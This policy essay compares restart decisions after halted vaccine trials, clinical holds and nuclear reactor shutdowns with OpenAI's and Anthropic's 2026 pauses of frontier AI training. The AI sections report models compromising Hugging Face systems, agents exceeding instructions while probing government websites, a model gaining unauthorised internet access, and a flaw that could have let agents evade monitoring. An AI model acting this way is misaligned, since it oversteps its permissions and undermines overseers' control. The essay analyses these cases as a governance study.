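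The trials that resumed earlier did not produce a cluster of similar illnesses either. Oxford's trials had recruited about 2,000 more people by the time the FDA allowed the American restart, and other volunteers had received second doses. By 4 November, Voysey and colleagues had recorded 84 serious adverse events in the vaccine group and 91 in the control group. They reported no transverse myelitis beyond the three known cases. This is only weak support for the quicker regulators' decisions, because there could easily be no cases among a few thousand more volunteers even if the vaccine occasionally caused the disorder.

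The FDA's wider search had the same weakness. If the virus used in the vaccine caused transverse myelitis in one person in 50,000, earlier trials would probably have missed it unless tens of thousands of people had taken part. The search could have detected a more common side effect, so finding none would have been useful. But it could not show whether the vaccine had made the British volunteer ill.

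Data from many more people did not settle the question either. *Association between covid-19 vaccination, SARS-CoV-2 infection, and risk of immune mediated neurological events* examined health records after vaccination. In its British data, fewer than five people had transverse myelitis after a first dose of the Oxford vaccine, and fewer than five had it after infection with the coronavirus. Such small numbers make any estimate of the added risk very uncertain, though they suggest that the disorder was rare after vaccination.

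Public use of the vaccine later revealed other rare harms. In March 2021 many European countries suspended the vaccine after Germany reported seven cases of blood clots, three of them fatal, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*. British and European regulators later listed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, as a very rare possible side effect, GEN reported. Neither condition was the one that had stopped the trials, and regulators had not warned of either after the six-day British review or the 47-day American one.

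The FDA therefore waited for a second opinion that agreed with the first. That does not make the review a mistake, because the agency could not have known the result in advance and the other regulators had relied heavily on one board. But the FDA could have got much of the same protection by letting vaccination resume in a small group under close monitoring while it waited for the older trials' data. Staged resumption would have suited a trial that had barely begun, and volunteers could have read in their consent forms that the review was still going on.

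## OpenAI's training pauses and resumptions in 2026

OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first halt combined a two-week pause in some training with longer holds on other work, and the second lasted at most 11 days. OpenAI's own managers decided to stop, set the conditions for restarting and judged when the company had met them. No regulator was in a position to check their judgment, whereas regulators could check AstraZeneca's view that it was safe to continue its vaccine trials after they stopped in 2020.

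### Why OpenAI stopped the first time

The first halt began in stages. In July, OpenAI's models compromised parts of Hugging Face during testing. The company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.

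OpenAI said early results for Astra were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", according to a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of Congress. The company had not established that Astra was that dangerous. Acting before it had proof was cautious, because a company that waits for proof might not get it until an attack happens.

Some outsiders thought OpenAI should have applied its policy sooner. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, believed the models in the Hugging Face incident had already reached the Critical level on "a plain reading" of the policy. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this, but promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. It is usually clear when a reactor operator has exceeded a safety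 limit, because the limits are numbers that can be checked with instruments, whereas deciding whether a model is "Critical" requires judgement, and the company that decides also bears the financial cost of a pause.

OpenAI was not entirely consistent about why it introduced the new safeguards. It told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), but its own announcement named the incident as one of two developments behind them. The reason affects what a restart should require. If it was the incident, OpenAI could have corrected the specific weaknesses involved and carried on, but if it was that its models had become more capable, every job using such a model needed stronger protection. OpenAI's response was closer to the second, since it applied its strictest safeguards to all work involving Astra and to all other cyber-related work.

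### Resuming one workload at a time

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. That training had resumed by 18 August, when OpenAI described the pause publicly.

For other work, OpenAI restored a more limited way for models to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some workloads restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. The requirements included stronger isolation for any job running code written by a model and stricter separation of high-risk work from the internet. Automated detectors also had to inspect the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Before the incident, OpenAI had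 not monitored every run that used tools.

This staged resumption resembled the FDA's use of partial holds. A single decision for the whole company would have either kept harmless experiments waiting or let dangerous ones restart with them. But OpenAI defined the requirements after it had stopped. According to Axios, its published framework had committed it to slowing work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. Outsiders did not learn the new requirements in any detail until some work had already resumed.

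OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first. This research can produce the evidence needed to restart everything else, and some of it requires running the dangerous model, Astra, whereas Belgium could test its flaked steel while the reactors were shut down. This order was sensible as long as safety experiments had to meet the same security standard as other work, and OpenAI's description suggests that they did.

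### The largest run

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks ended. It first wanted to train and evaluate models at a smaller scale to observe their behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that the models act as intended and respond to human oversight).

OpenAI had not published what evidence would be enough. An engineer can check whether a job is isolated from the internet, but "more evidence of alignment" could mean one successful experiment or a year of them. The NRC's test of character at Three Mile Island was similarly open-ended.

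Small-scale training may also fail to reveal how the large run will behave. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in September, writing that new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. If so, good behaviour in smaller runs is a reason to move up one scale, but not several at once. A series of intermediate runs, each with its own review, would address that concern better than a single decision to start the largest one.

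OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether its largest run went ahead. The run may have been included when the company resumed frontier training in October, but Reuters' reports of the restart do not mention it. The longest-lasting part of the August halt may therefore have ended without public notice, or may still be in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company also planned to revise the framework under which it had stopped. A company can have good reasons to improve its rules during a halt, but outsiders then need to know which version it applied when it restarted.

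### The September halt

OpenAI paused training again in the last full week of September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that news of the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites that summer. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) gave a different trigger: a research model had gained limited internet access in September. Both may have contributed. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, said the pause followed a series of incidents, one of which exposed users' images.

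The halt covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. It set no test for resumption that it could fail. OpenAI also faced no prospect of a federal order extending the halt, since President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

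The September incident is evidence that OpenAI resumed some work too early in August. The government-website incidents may have happened before the August safeguards existed, but the model gained internet access after OpenAI announced stronger separation from the internet. In August, the company wrote that it had only "started implementing" its new requirements. It is not public whether the job involved had already moved to the more secure systems.

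OpenAI can reply that it contained the incident and quickly stopped again, as a staged restart is supposed to allow. The known harm was also small compared with the deaths after Juno's restart. The federal agencies involved said the agents had not obtained nonpublic information or affected the agencies' systems. But a company that learns from accidents in the outside world that its safeguards are inadequate is relying partly on luck to keep those accidents minor.

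On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Deciding to resume training therefore did not settle whether the resulting model was fit to release.

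### Safety cases for training

On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for restarting and continuing frontier training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, like the ones Electrabel wrote for its flawed reactor vessels. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

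卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the documentation should cover:

- how the training itself discourages bad behaviour, including a search for flawed tasks that reward cheating, and checks on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test;
- how the company confines the model, with repeated attempts to find weaknesses and records that nobody can alter afterwards;
- how monitoring will catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and how quickly staff must respond to an alert.

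If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run should stop automatically. This improves on the August rule, which relied on staff to pause the work, because an automatic stop still works when the people on duty are asleep or reluctant to interrupt an expensive run.

The review procedure is stricter than those of many regulators. A colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in its argument, estimate the risk separately and write a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If NRC commissioners had each held such a veto in 1985, Commissioner Asselstine's vote against restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1 would have kept it shut.

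Unlike the NRC's commissioners, who did not work for the reactor's owner, everyone with a veto at OpenAI is employed by the company that wants the model, and at least one of them is responsible for producing it. To counter this, the guidelines hold the senior leader of each run personally accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, with consequences for their performance review. The Safety and Security Committee could see the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to check it. These are useful checks, but neither the committee nor the auditors are listed as having a veto.

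The guidelines also cover evidence that turns out to be wrong. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately carry out a plan to pause every affected run. South Korea's regulator responded more narrowly to the forged certificates of 2012, stopping only the two reactors with most of the affected parts.

After a serious incident, OpenAI would run experiments to find out how training had produced the behaviour. It would warn affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after the investigation. The plan does not mention publishing the safety cases themselves.

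OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect when it published them, and it resumed training three days later. Public accounts of the restart describe security tests but do not show whether anyone wrote a safety case or a dissent report for the resumed runs. The guidelines may therefore describe how OpenAI intends to approve later runs more than how it approved these.

### The October restart and outside checks

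Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and one flaw in widely used software, which it reported to the software's maintainers. OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training. KSL reported that the restart covered RL training and the company's internal use of its most advanced models.

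This was a better basis for a restart than a promise to be careful, because the tests tried to defeat the new safeguards and the ban on internet access did not depend on predicting how a model might use that access. Finding new flaws suggested that the testing was serious, but it also showed that the August work had missed some weaknesses, and another round of tests might have found more.

| | First halt | September halt |
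|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | Hugging Face incident; possible Critical capability in Astra | Unauthorised internet access; agents exceeding their instructions |
| Duration | Two weeks for RL on models meant for release; longer for other work | At most 11 days |
| Restart standard public when work stopped | A general requirement for adequate safeguards | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
| Public announcement of restart | 18 August, with some work still paused | 23 October, 22 days after training resumed |
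| Known outside approval | None | None |

Software engineers can fix some security problems in hours, whereas replacing a reactor's cables takes months, so the short September halt does not prove that OpenAI was careless. But the FDA's five-day hold on Juno's cancer therapy shows that a quick, plausible remedy may not address every cause.

The delay in announcing the restart is harder to justify. For three weeks, outsiders had no official confirmation that training had resumed and no chance to question the decision. OpenAI could have announced the date and the general conditions on 1 October and published the technical details later, even if it needed to keep some flaws secret until other companies could fix them.

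On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in an internal OpenAI system, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, Reuters reported, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review was separate from the September halt, so it is not evidence for or against the repairs made before the restart. It does show that outsiders with access could find problems, and a natural next step would be to let them test the repairs before training resumes.

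OpenAI's relations with such outsiders came into dispute in October, when it dismissed three safety researchers. One had co-led its work on safety cases, and another had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but the answer affects the value of the September guidelines, because dissent reports are useful only if employees expect to keep their jobs after writing harsh ones.

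### Anthropic's position on pausing

Anthropic had once made a unilateral commitment to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in its models. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described as dialling back its language.

Anthropic claimed in August that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. This is reasonable in principle, because a halt is costly and a company with working safeguards gains little by copying a competitor that has just found its own inadequate. But outsiders had no good way to confirm the claim, and Axios noted when reporting it that every major AI lab had recently disclosed cyber incidents. The FDA stopped one of Regenxbio's gene therapies because it shared a risk found in another, but no agency had the power to ask whether Anthropic's training shared the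 risks that had stopped OpenAI's.

Competition, the other main argument against a lone pause, is a better reason to make a halt short or joint than to avoid one. A careful company that stops may lose its lead to a less careful one, which would leave the public no safer. OpenAI said that its September halt hurt its competitive position, according to 凤凰网. But a company that is losing control of its models endangers the public whatever its competitors are doing.

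In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on risks could keep up. On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had now delayed some of its own training. Amodei's new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposed principles for legislation.

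Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

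OpenAI interrupted work in which a model might already be acting on other systems, so stopping removed an immediate danger. Anthropic's delay to pretraining postpones a more capable model, which gives the company time to prepare but does not make its current models safer. Stopping before a run begins also costs less than stopping halfway through, and a company that has not yet had an accident can consider its safeguards under less pressure.

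Anthropic's condition for starting again is no clearer than OpenAI's was. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. That is better than a fixed date alone, because the company has said that reaching that date will not be enough. But Anthropic will judge its own progress, and unless it publishes its standard and evidence, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the model was ready in January or the company was unwilling to wait longer.

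## Fixing the known cause or passing a full new review

When OpenAI and Anthropic set their own conditions for resuming training, they also decided how much of their work to re-examine. Regulators have mostly required either a fix for the known cause or full relicensing. Fixing the known cause is usually quicker, but it works only if someone has identified the right defects. Regulators sometimes start with the narrower fix and then widen it, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant where workers found a hole in the reactor vessel's lid in 2002.

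### The hole at Davis-Besse

The lid, called the vessel head, has 69 nozzles through which machinery moves the control rods. In August 2001, after cracks appeared in similar nozzles at another plant, the NRC told operators to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, argued that its earlier inspections were good enough, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

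In early March workers found a pineapple-sized cavity where water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's water, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining and the backup safety systems had both failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), FirstEnergy later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's safety.

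The NRC oversaw the shutdown under Chapter 0350 of its inspection manual, which covers reactors shut because of poor performance or a serious event. A panel of NRC officials draws up a restart checklist and records the evidence for closing each item. The head of the NRC's regional office then approves the restart, normally with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters. The panel usually stays in place for another three to six months.

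Under the current version, the NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), the panel should concentrate on problems related to the shutdown. But it can add an unrelated fault if the NRC rates the risk as white or worse on a scale of green, white, yellow and red. It can also add anything that leaves the NRC without assurance that the operator will run the plant safely.

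### From metal to safety culture

The first requirements at Davis-Besse concerned the damaged reactor head. In March 2002 FirstEnergy made six commitments, including preserving pieces of the head as evidence, finding the cause, and checking the rest of the cooling system for similar corrosion. The panel issued its checklist in August and revised it three times. The final version, attached to the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), had 31 items, which covered the plant's management, its radiation protection and the accuracy of the documents it sent to the NRC. One item dealt with a separate design fault that FirstEnergy had found during the shutdown. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, after an accident, fine debris could have damaged the pumps that inject emergency water.

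The panel looked beyond the damaged metal because the leak had gone on for years and the plant's staff should have caught it. FirstEnergy concluded that its managers had put production first and done the minimum the rules required. The NRC's routine ratings were little help to the panel. Under the rules quoted in the NRC's *Davis-Besse IMC 0350 Panel Process Plan* (2004), the panel was supposed to focus on problems that routine oversight had identified, but FirstEnergy noted in its restart plan that every rating had been green before workers found the cavity.

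Safety culture, meaning the priority that people at a plant actually give to safety, was among the last items settled. The NRC had few guidelines for judging it, so its inspectors borrowed international ones and interviewed 59 people at the plant. They also examined how FirstEnergy measured its own culture. At one point the company simply averaged its ratings, but it changed the method after the inspectors objected that averaging could hide a serious weakness among minor matters.

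In a November 2003 survey, several important groups of staff answered some questions more negatively than they had in March. On 27 February 2004, the NRC (2004) still could not close the item because it did not understand why the answers had become more negative. Ten days later, it closed the item and approved the restart, leaving some of its reasons for a later inspection report. The improvement may have been real, but the public could not check the full basis for the decision when the NRC announced it.

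FirstEnergy declared the plant almost ready in November 2003, but equipment failures and new inspection findings then forced a delay. The NRC took this as evidence that the company was still poor at assessing itself. The agency ordered yearly outside assessments for five years and an extra inspection of the vessel partway through the next fuel cycle.

*Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had wanted the NRC to revoke the plant's licence, reports that the reactor shut down again one day after restarting because of faulty valves that were not on the checklist. No checklist can include every fault in a plant that has stood idle for two years, which is a good reason to raise power gradually. The Toledo Blade's *Davis-Besse stirs again* (2004) reports that FirstEnergy planned to take about two weeks to reach full power.

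The main repair, a replacement reactor head, had a more important weakness. FirstEnergy had fitted an unused head from a cancelled plant in Michigan. The Toledo Blade's *Davis Besse having problems with current reactor head* (2010) reports that its nozzles contained an alloy the industry was phasing out, although officials expected at least 10 to 15 years without trouble. In March 2010 inspectors found cracks, and the company repaired 24 nozzles, two of which had leaked while the reactor was running.

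This time the leaks had not noticeably corroded the head, and the NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* rated the safety significance as very low. FirstEnergy then brought forward the installation of another head, with nozzles less prone to cracking, as World Nuclear News' *Davis-Besse vessel head replacement underway* reported. The first replacement head had removed the damaged steel, but its nozzles were still prone to cracking, so safety depended on finding new cracks early.

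### The cases side by side

The table gives the number of months from halt to restart. For the two Japanese reviews, it instead gives the months from application to commercial operation, and for the court halts, the months each order lasted. A dash means that published accounts contain nothing relevant.

| Restart | Standard | Who decided | Months halted | Staged? | Courts | Later harm or trouble |
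|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 1, 1985 | Cause-specific, widened to integrity | NRC commissioners | 75 | Yes | Four-month stay; NRC won | No serious accident |
| Davis-Besse, 2004 | Cause-specific, widened to safety culture | NRC regional head | 25 | Gradual rise in power | Later prosecution for false statements | Cracked nozzles in 2010, caught early |
| Sendai 1, 2015 | Full relicensing | NRA, then governor | 26 | Checks during start-up | – | – |
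| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, 2026 | Full relicensing | NRA, then governor | 151 | Pause during start-up | – | Alarms and a brief shutdown |
| Takahama 3 and 4, Ikata 3 (court halts) | Judges' review of the safety evidence | Courts | 8 to 14 per order | – | Judges imposed and lifted four orders | – |
| Doel 3 and Tihange 2, 2013 | Safety case for the flaws | FANC | About 9 to 12 | No, but some tests deferred | – | Bad test results and a second halt |
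| Doel 3 and Tihange 2, 2015 | Revised safety case | FANC | About 21 | – | Neighbours' suit failed | Flaws did not grow |
| Yeonggwang 5 and 6, 2013 | Cause-specific | NSSC | 2 | – | Criminal trials | Forged cable tests found at other reactors |
| Shin-Kori 1 and 2, Shin-Wolsong 1, 2014 | Cause-specific | NSSC | 7 to 9 | – | Criminal trials | More fake certificates |
| Tradipitant for motion sickness, 2025 | FDA dropped its demand for a dog study | FDA | Not public | Partial hold | Suit over another tradipitant trial failed | – |
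| JCAR015, 2016 | Cause-specific | FDA | 0.2 | – | – | Two deaths |
| AT132, 2020 | Cause-specific (lower dose) | FDA | 6 | – | – | One death |
| Pfizer's Duchenne therapy, 2022 | Closer monitoring | FDA | 4 | – | – | One death |
| RGX-121, 2026 | Closer monitoring | FDA | At most 3.5 | – | – | Spinal masses in patients treated earlier |
| AstraZeneca vaccine, 2020 | Benefit against risk, cause unknown | Five regulators; the company in Japan | 0.2 to 1.5 | – | – | No similar cases reported by November 2020 |
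| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stronger security for each workload | OpenAI | 0.5, longer for some work | Yes | – | Unauthorised internet access in September |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | "Additional safeguards" | OpenAI | At most 0.4 | – | – | – |

Narrow standards do not guarantee quick restarts. Davis-Besse took almost as long as Sendai 1, and Three Mile Island Unit 1 took far longer, though damaged steam generators would have kept it shut for much of that time anyway. In both American cases, investigators kept finding new reasons to distrust the operator. A regulator that begins with a short list of requirements may end up doing something close to a full review, without telling the operator at the start how much it would have to prove.

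Problems tended to recur where nobody had established the cause or where nobody had shown that the remedy worked. The replaced cables in South Korea are the clearest contrast, because investigators knew exactly what was wrong and a laboratory tested the new cable before the restart. This pattern is suggestive at best, since the gene therapies are in the table because something went wrong later.

The table cannot show which standard makes reactors safer. No reactor in it has had a serious accident since restarting, whichever standard applied, and such accidents are too rare for a handful of restarts to reveal a difference. Courts affected restarts mainly in the reactor cases, and no court order kept a reactor shut for much longer than a year.

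### The risk that remains after a fix

A simple calculation shows why diagnosis matters so much. Let *r* be the risk of the harm that prompted the halt, over some fixed period, if nothing changes. Let *q* be the probability that the diagnosis is right, and *f* the share of the risk that remains after a correct fix. If a fix for the wrong cause does nothing, the remaining risk is:

*r*(*qf* + 1 − *q*)

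Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 5 percent, *q* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1. The remaining risk is then 5 percent × (0.08 + 0.2), or 1.4 percent. A perfect repair would remove only 0.4 percentage points of this, leaving the 1 percent that comes from the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. Raising *q* to 0.95 with the same imperfect repair would reduce the risk to about 0.7 percent, so the operator gains more here from testing the diagnosis than from perfecting the repair.

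The assumption that a wrong fix does nothing is often too pessimistic. A lower dose of a gene therapy may help even if doctors have misunderstood the injury, and cutting a model off from the internet limits what it can do, whatever the cause of its behavior. If such a measure halved the risk even when the diagnosis was wrong, the remaining risk in the example would fall from 1.4 to 0.9 percent. A wrong fix can also increase the risk, for instance if staff trust it and monitor less closely.

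Real failures may also have several causes, as the deaths in Juno's trial probably did, so a diagnosis can be only partly right. The formula also leaves out unrelated dangers. At Davis-Besse, even a perfect new head would not have fixed the emergency pumps. Finding such faults is the main advantage of a full review, and whether it justifies the delay depends on how likely they are and how much harm waiting would do.

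### When each standard fits

Fixing only the known cause is appropriate when engineers understand the fault, it is the only one, and they can test the repair before restarting and check everywhere else the fault might occur. A full new review would then add delay but little safety. Davis-Besse met only some of these conditions. Inspectors could verify that the replacement reactor head was sound, but its nozzles remained vulnerable to the kind of cracking that had caused the leak.

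If the cause is in doubt, the regulator should require tests aimed at the uncertain point, like those on Belgium's irradiated steel. A full review may be the wrong response, because reviewers can spend years on unrelated matters. Rechecking how Juno manufactured its cells, trained its doctors and kept its records might never have explained why patients' brains swelled. If the tests cannot settle the cause and waiting would do harm, the restart should proceed in stages, with protections that still work if the diagnosis is wrong.

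Forged evidence requires a wider check, because a person who falsified one document may have falsified others. The regulator needs to re-examine everything that relies on that person's statements, preferably with samples and tests that the operator does not control. Before approving Davis-Besse's restart, the NRC inspected whether the company's records and submissions were complete and accurate, although the criminal investigation was still under way. Full relicensing would be excessive if most of the safety evidence came from independent sources. It could also fail if the same company supplied the new evidence, as Chubu Electric did at Hamaoka.

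Full relicensing fits best when an accident discredits the rules themselves, as Fukushima did in Japan. The regulator can limit the new review to the rules in doubt, but every plant licensed under them needs to pass it.

Davis-Besse exposed failures in the NRC's oversight more than in its licensing rules. GAO found that inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion without recognising their importance. The agency also had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down. It underestimated the risk of letting Davis-Besse run into 2002, and even its low estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. The NRC responded by requiring more extensive vessel inspections and training its inspectors better, without making other plants apply for new licences. These measures were proportionate to the corrosion problem, but GAO complained that the NRC had no plans to fix wider weaknesses,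 such as its failure to notice early signs of declining safety.

### Sound operators

Full relicensing makes every operator pay for an accident at one plant. A utility with a well-built reactor can lose years of income and spend heavily on upgrades even though nobody has found anything wrong with the reactor. The policy may also weaken the incentive to run a plant well, since a good record does not protect a company from being shut down with the rest.

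A regulator may not know which operators are sound. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" while the vessel head at Davis-Besse was probably corroding, and so inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. When an accident discredits the rules, a good record under those rules is weak evidence that an operator is sound. A sound operator should eventually pass the new review, though it will not get back the time it lost.

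This answer justifies reviewing every operator, but not necessarily keeping every plant shut until the review ends. Japan let two reactors at Ohi run under provisional measures in 2012, and after the Three Mile Island accident the NRC let Rancho Seco resume before any hearing. A regulator could start with the plants that face the greatest hazards and let others run under temporary limits for a fixed period. The deadline would need to be firm, because an operator already earning money has less reason to finish its upgrades. Plants that cannot show they are at least provisionally safe against the hazard that caused the accident should stay shut, however good their records.

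## Proposed rules for resuming frontier AI training

A government that halted AI training could require a fix for the known cause or a full new review, but it would have few written rules for either. Most proposals for limiting AI focus on how to stop or slow development. Finke noted that how a limit should loosen or end had received little attention, and that some people see the lack of agreement about this as an obstacle to any treaty.

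### Ending a treaty limit

Finke assumes that the parties to his cap on computing power are China and the members of NATO. He judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it;
- verifiability, or whether the signatories can tell without ambiguity that the condition holds;
- preservation of sovereignty, or whether a state could still get out if its view of AI changed;
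- precedent, or how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. His grades are:

| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
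|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the limit stays unless all parties agree to end it) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
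| Conditions that a later body will write | – | – | High | Medium |

No condition is both highly accurate and easy to verify. Incidents are fairly easy to count, and one database listed 370 in 2025. But a year with few incidents among models below the cap is weak evidence about models above it, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A global project would end the race between companies, but its managers would still have to decide when training was safe.

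"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the most accurate condition because it concerns the danger itself, but someone has to judge progress. Finke considers a council of experts for this. If governments asked the council for the overall probability of catastrophe, they might reject its answer because they weighed unemployment or rogue AI differently. They could instead ask it narrower questions, such as whether a capable model can resist determined attempts to make it produce harmful output.

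Even a narrow test can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them defeated it on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A treaty that accepted the 3,000-hour result would have loosened its limit based on evidence that public testing soon overturned.

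Earlier treaties offer little help. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover how one state may leave, and even that causes disputes. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal. The treaties probably lack such criteria because governments want limits on nuclear and biological weapons to last. Most proposed limits on AI, by contrast, are meant to be temporary.

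Finke therefore recommends a fixed five-year period, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the signatories would have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. He set the notice period for leaving early at four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

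Japan did something similar after Fukushima, when the NRA wrote its new requirements in ten months while most reactors were idle. But the NRA could draw on foreign rules and decades of engineering. An AI body would have to wait for research that might not succeed, so five years may be too short to learn what the rules should contain, even though it is a long time to draft them.

The plan is weakest when the parties disagree. An extension needs their agreement, so a state that wanted unlimited training could apparently reject every proposed condition and let the treaty lapse. A clinical hold, by contrast, continues until the FDA lifts it. Finke could reply that states would not join a treaty that a single holdout could prolong forever, especially since he assumes nobody could physically stop a violator. He also suggests letting a chosen subset of signatories approve the next phase, which would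 make it harder for one state to block it.

### How sure to be, and who decides

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets a much higher standard. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a worldwide halt to frontier AI. Under their proposal, the halt would end only when humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced development would not cause a catastrophe. They expect this to take years or decades, and write that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems with confidence.

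Their standard concerns the right thing, but nobody could apply it as written because it doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, what would justify that confidence, or who would judge. They leave most of these questions to be answered during the halt, when they expect far more people to be working on them. In the meantime, governments could permit narrow AI for medicine and biology, and perhaps one closely monitored international project. The halt would therefore loosen for some types of work, as a partial clinical hold does, long before anyone met the full standard.

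A plan from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would let training resume much sooner. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats a complete pause as a stopgap. During it, companies could use their computers only to run existing models for customers. The government would then replace the pause with one of two limits:

- Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
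- Companies could use AI to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

Auditors with extensive access inside the companies could check either limit without deciding whether a model was safe. Requiring companies to publish the safety research would discourage them from secretly using that computing power to improve their models, because they would have to share the results with their competitors.

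Eventually the group would replace these limits with a cap on risk. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would combine their estimates. The group suggests an illustrative limit of roughly 1 percent per company per month, which it acknowledges is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

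A monthly cap on risk also does not limit total risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42 percent over 18 months and 60 percent over 30. A slower pace gives researchers more time but adds months in which companies run the permitted risk, so the cap would have to fall as the dangerous period grew longer.

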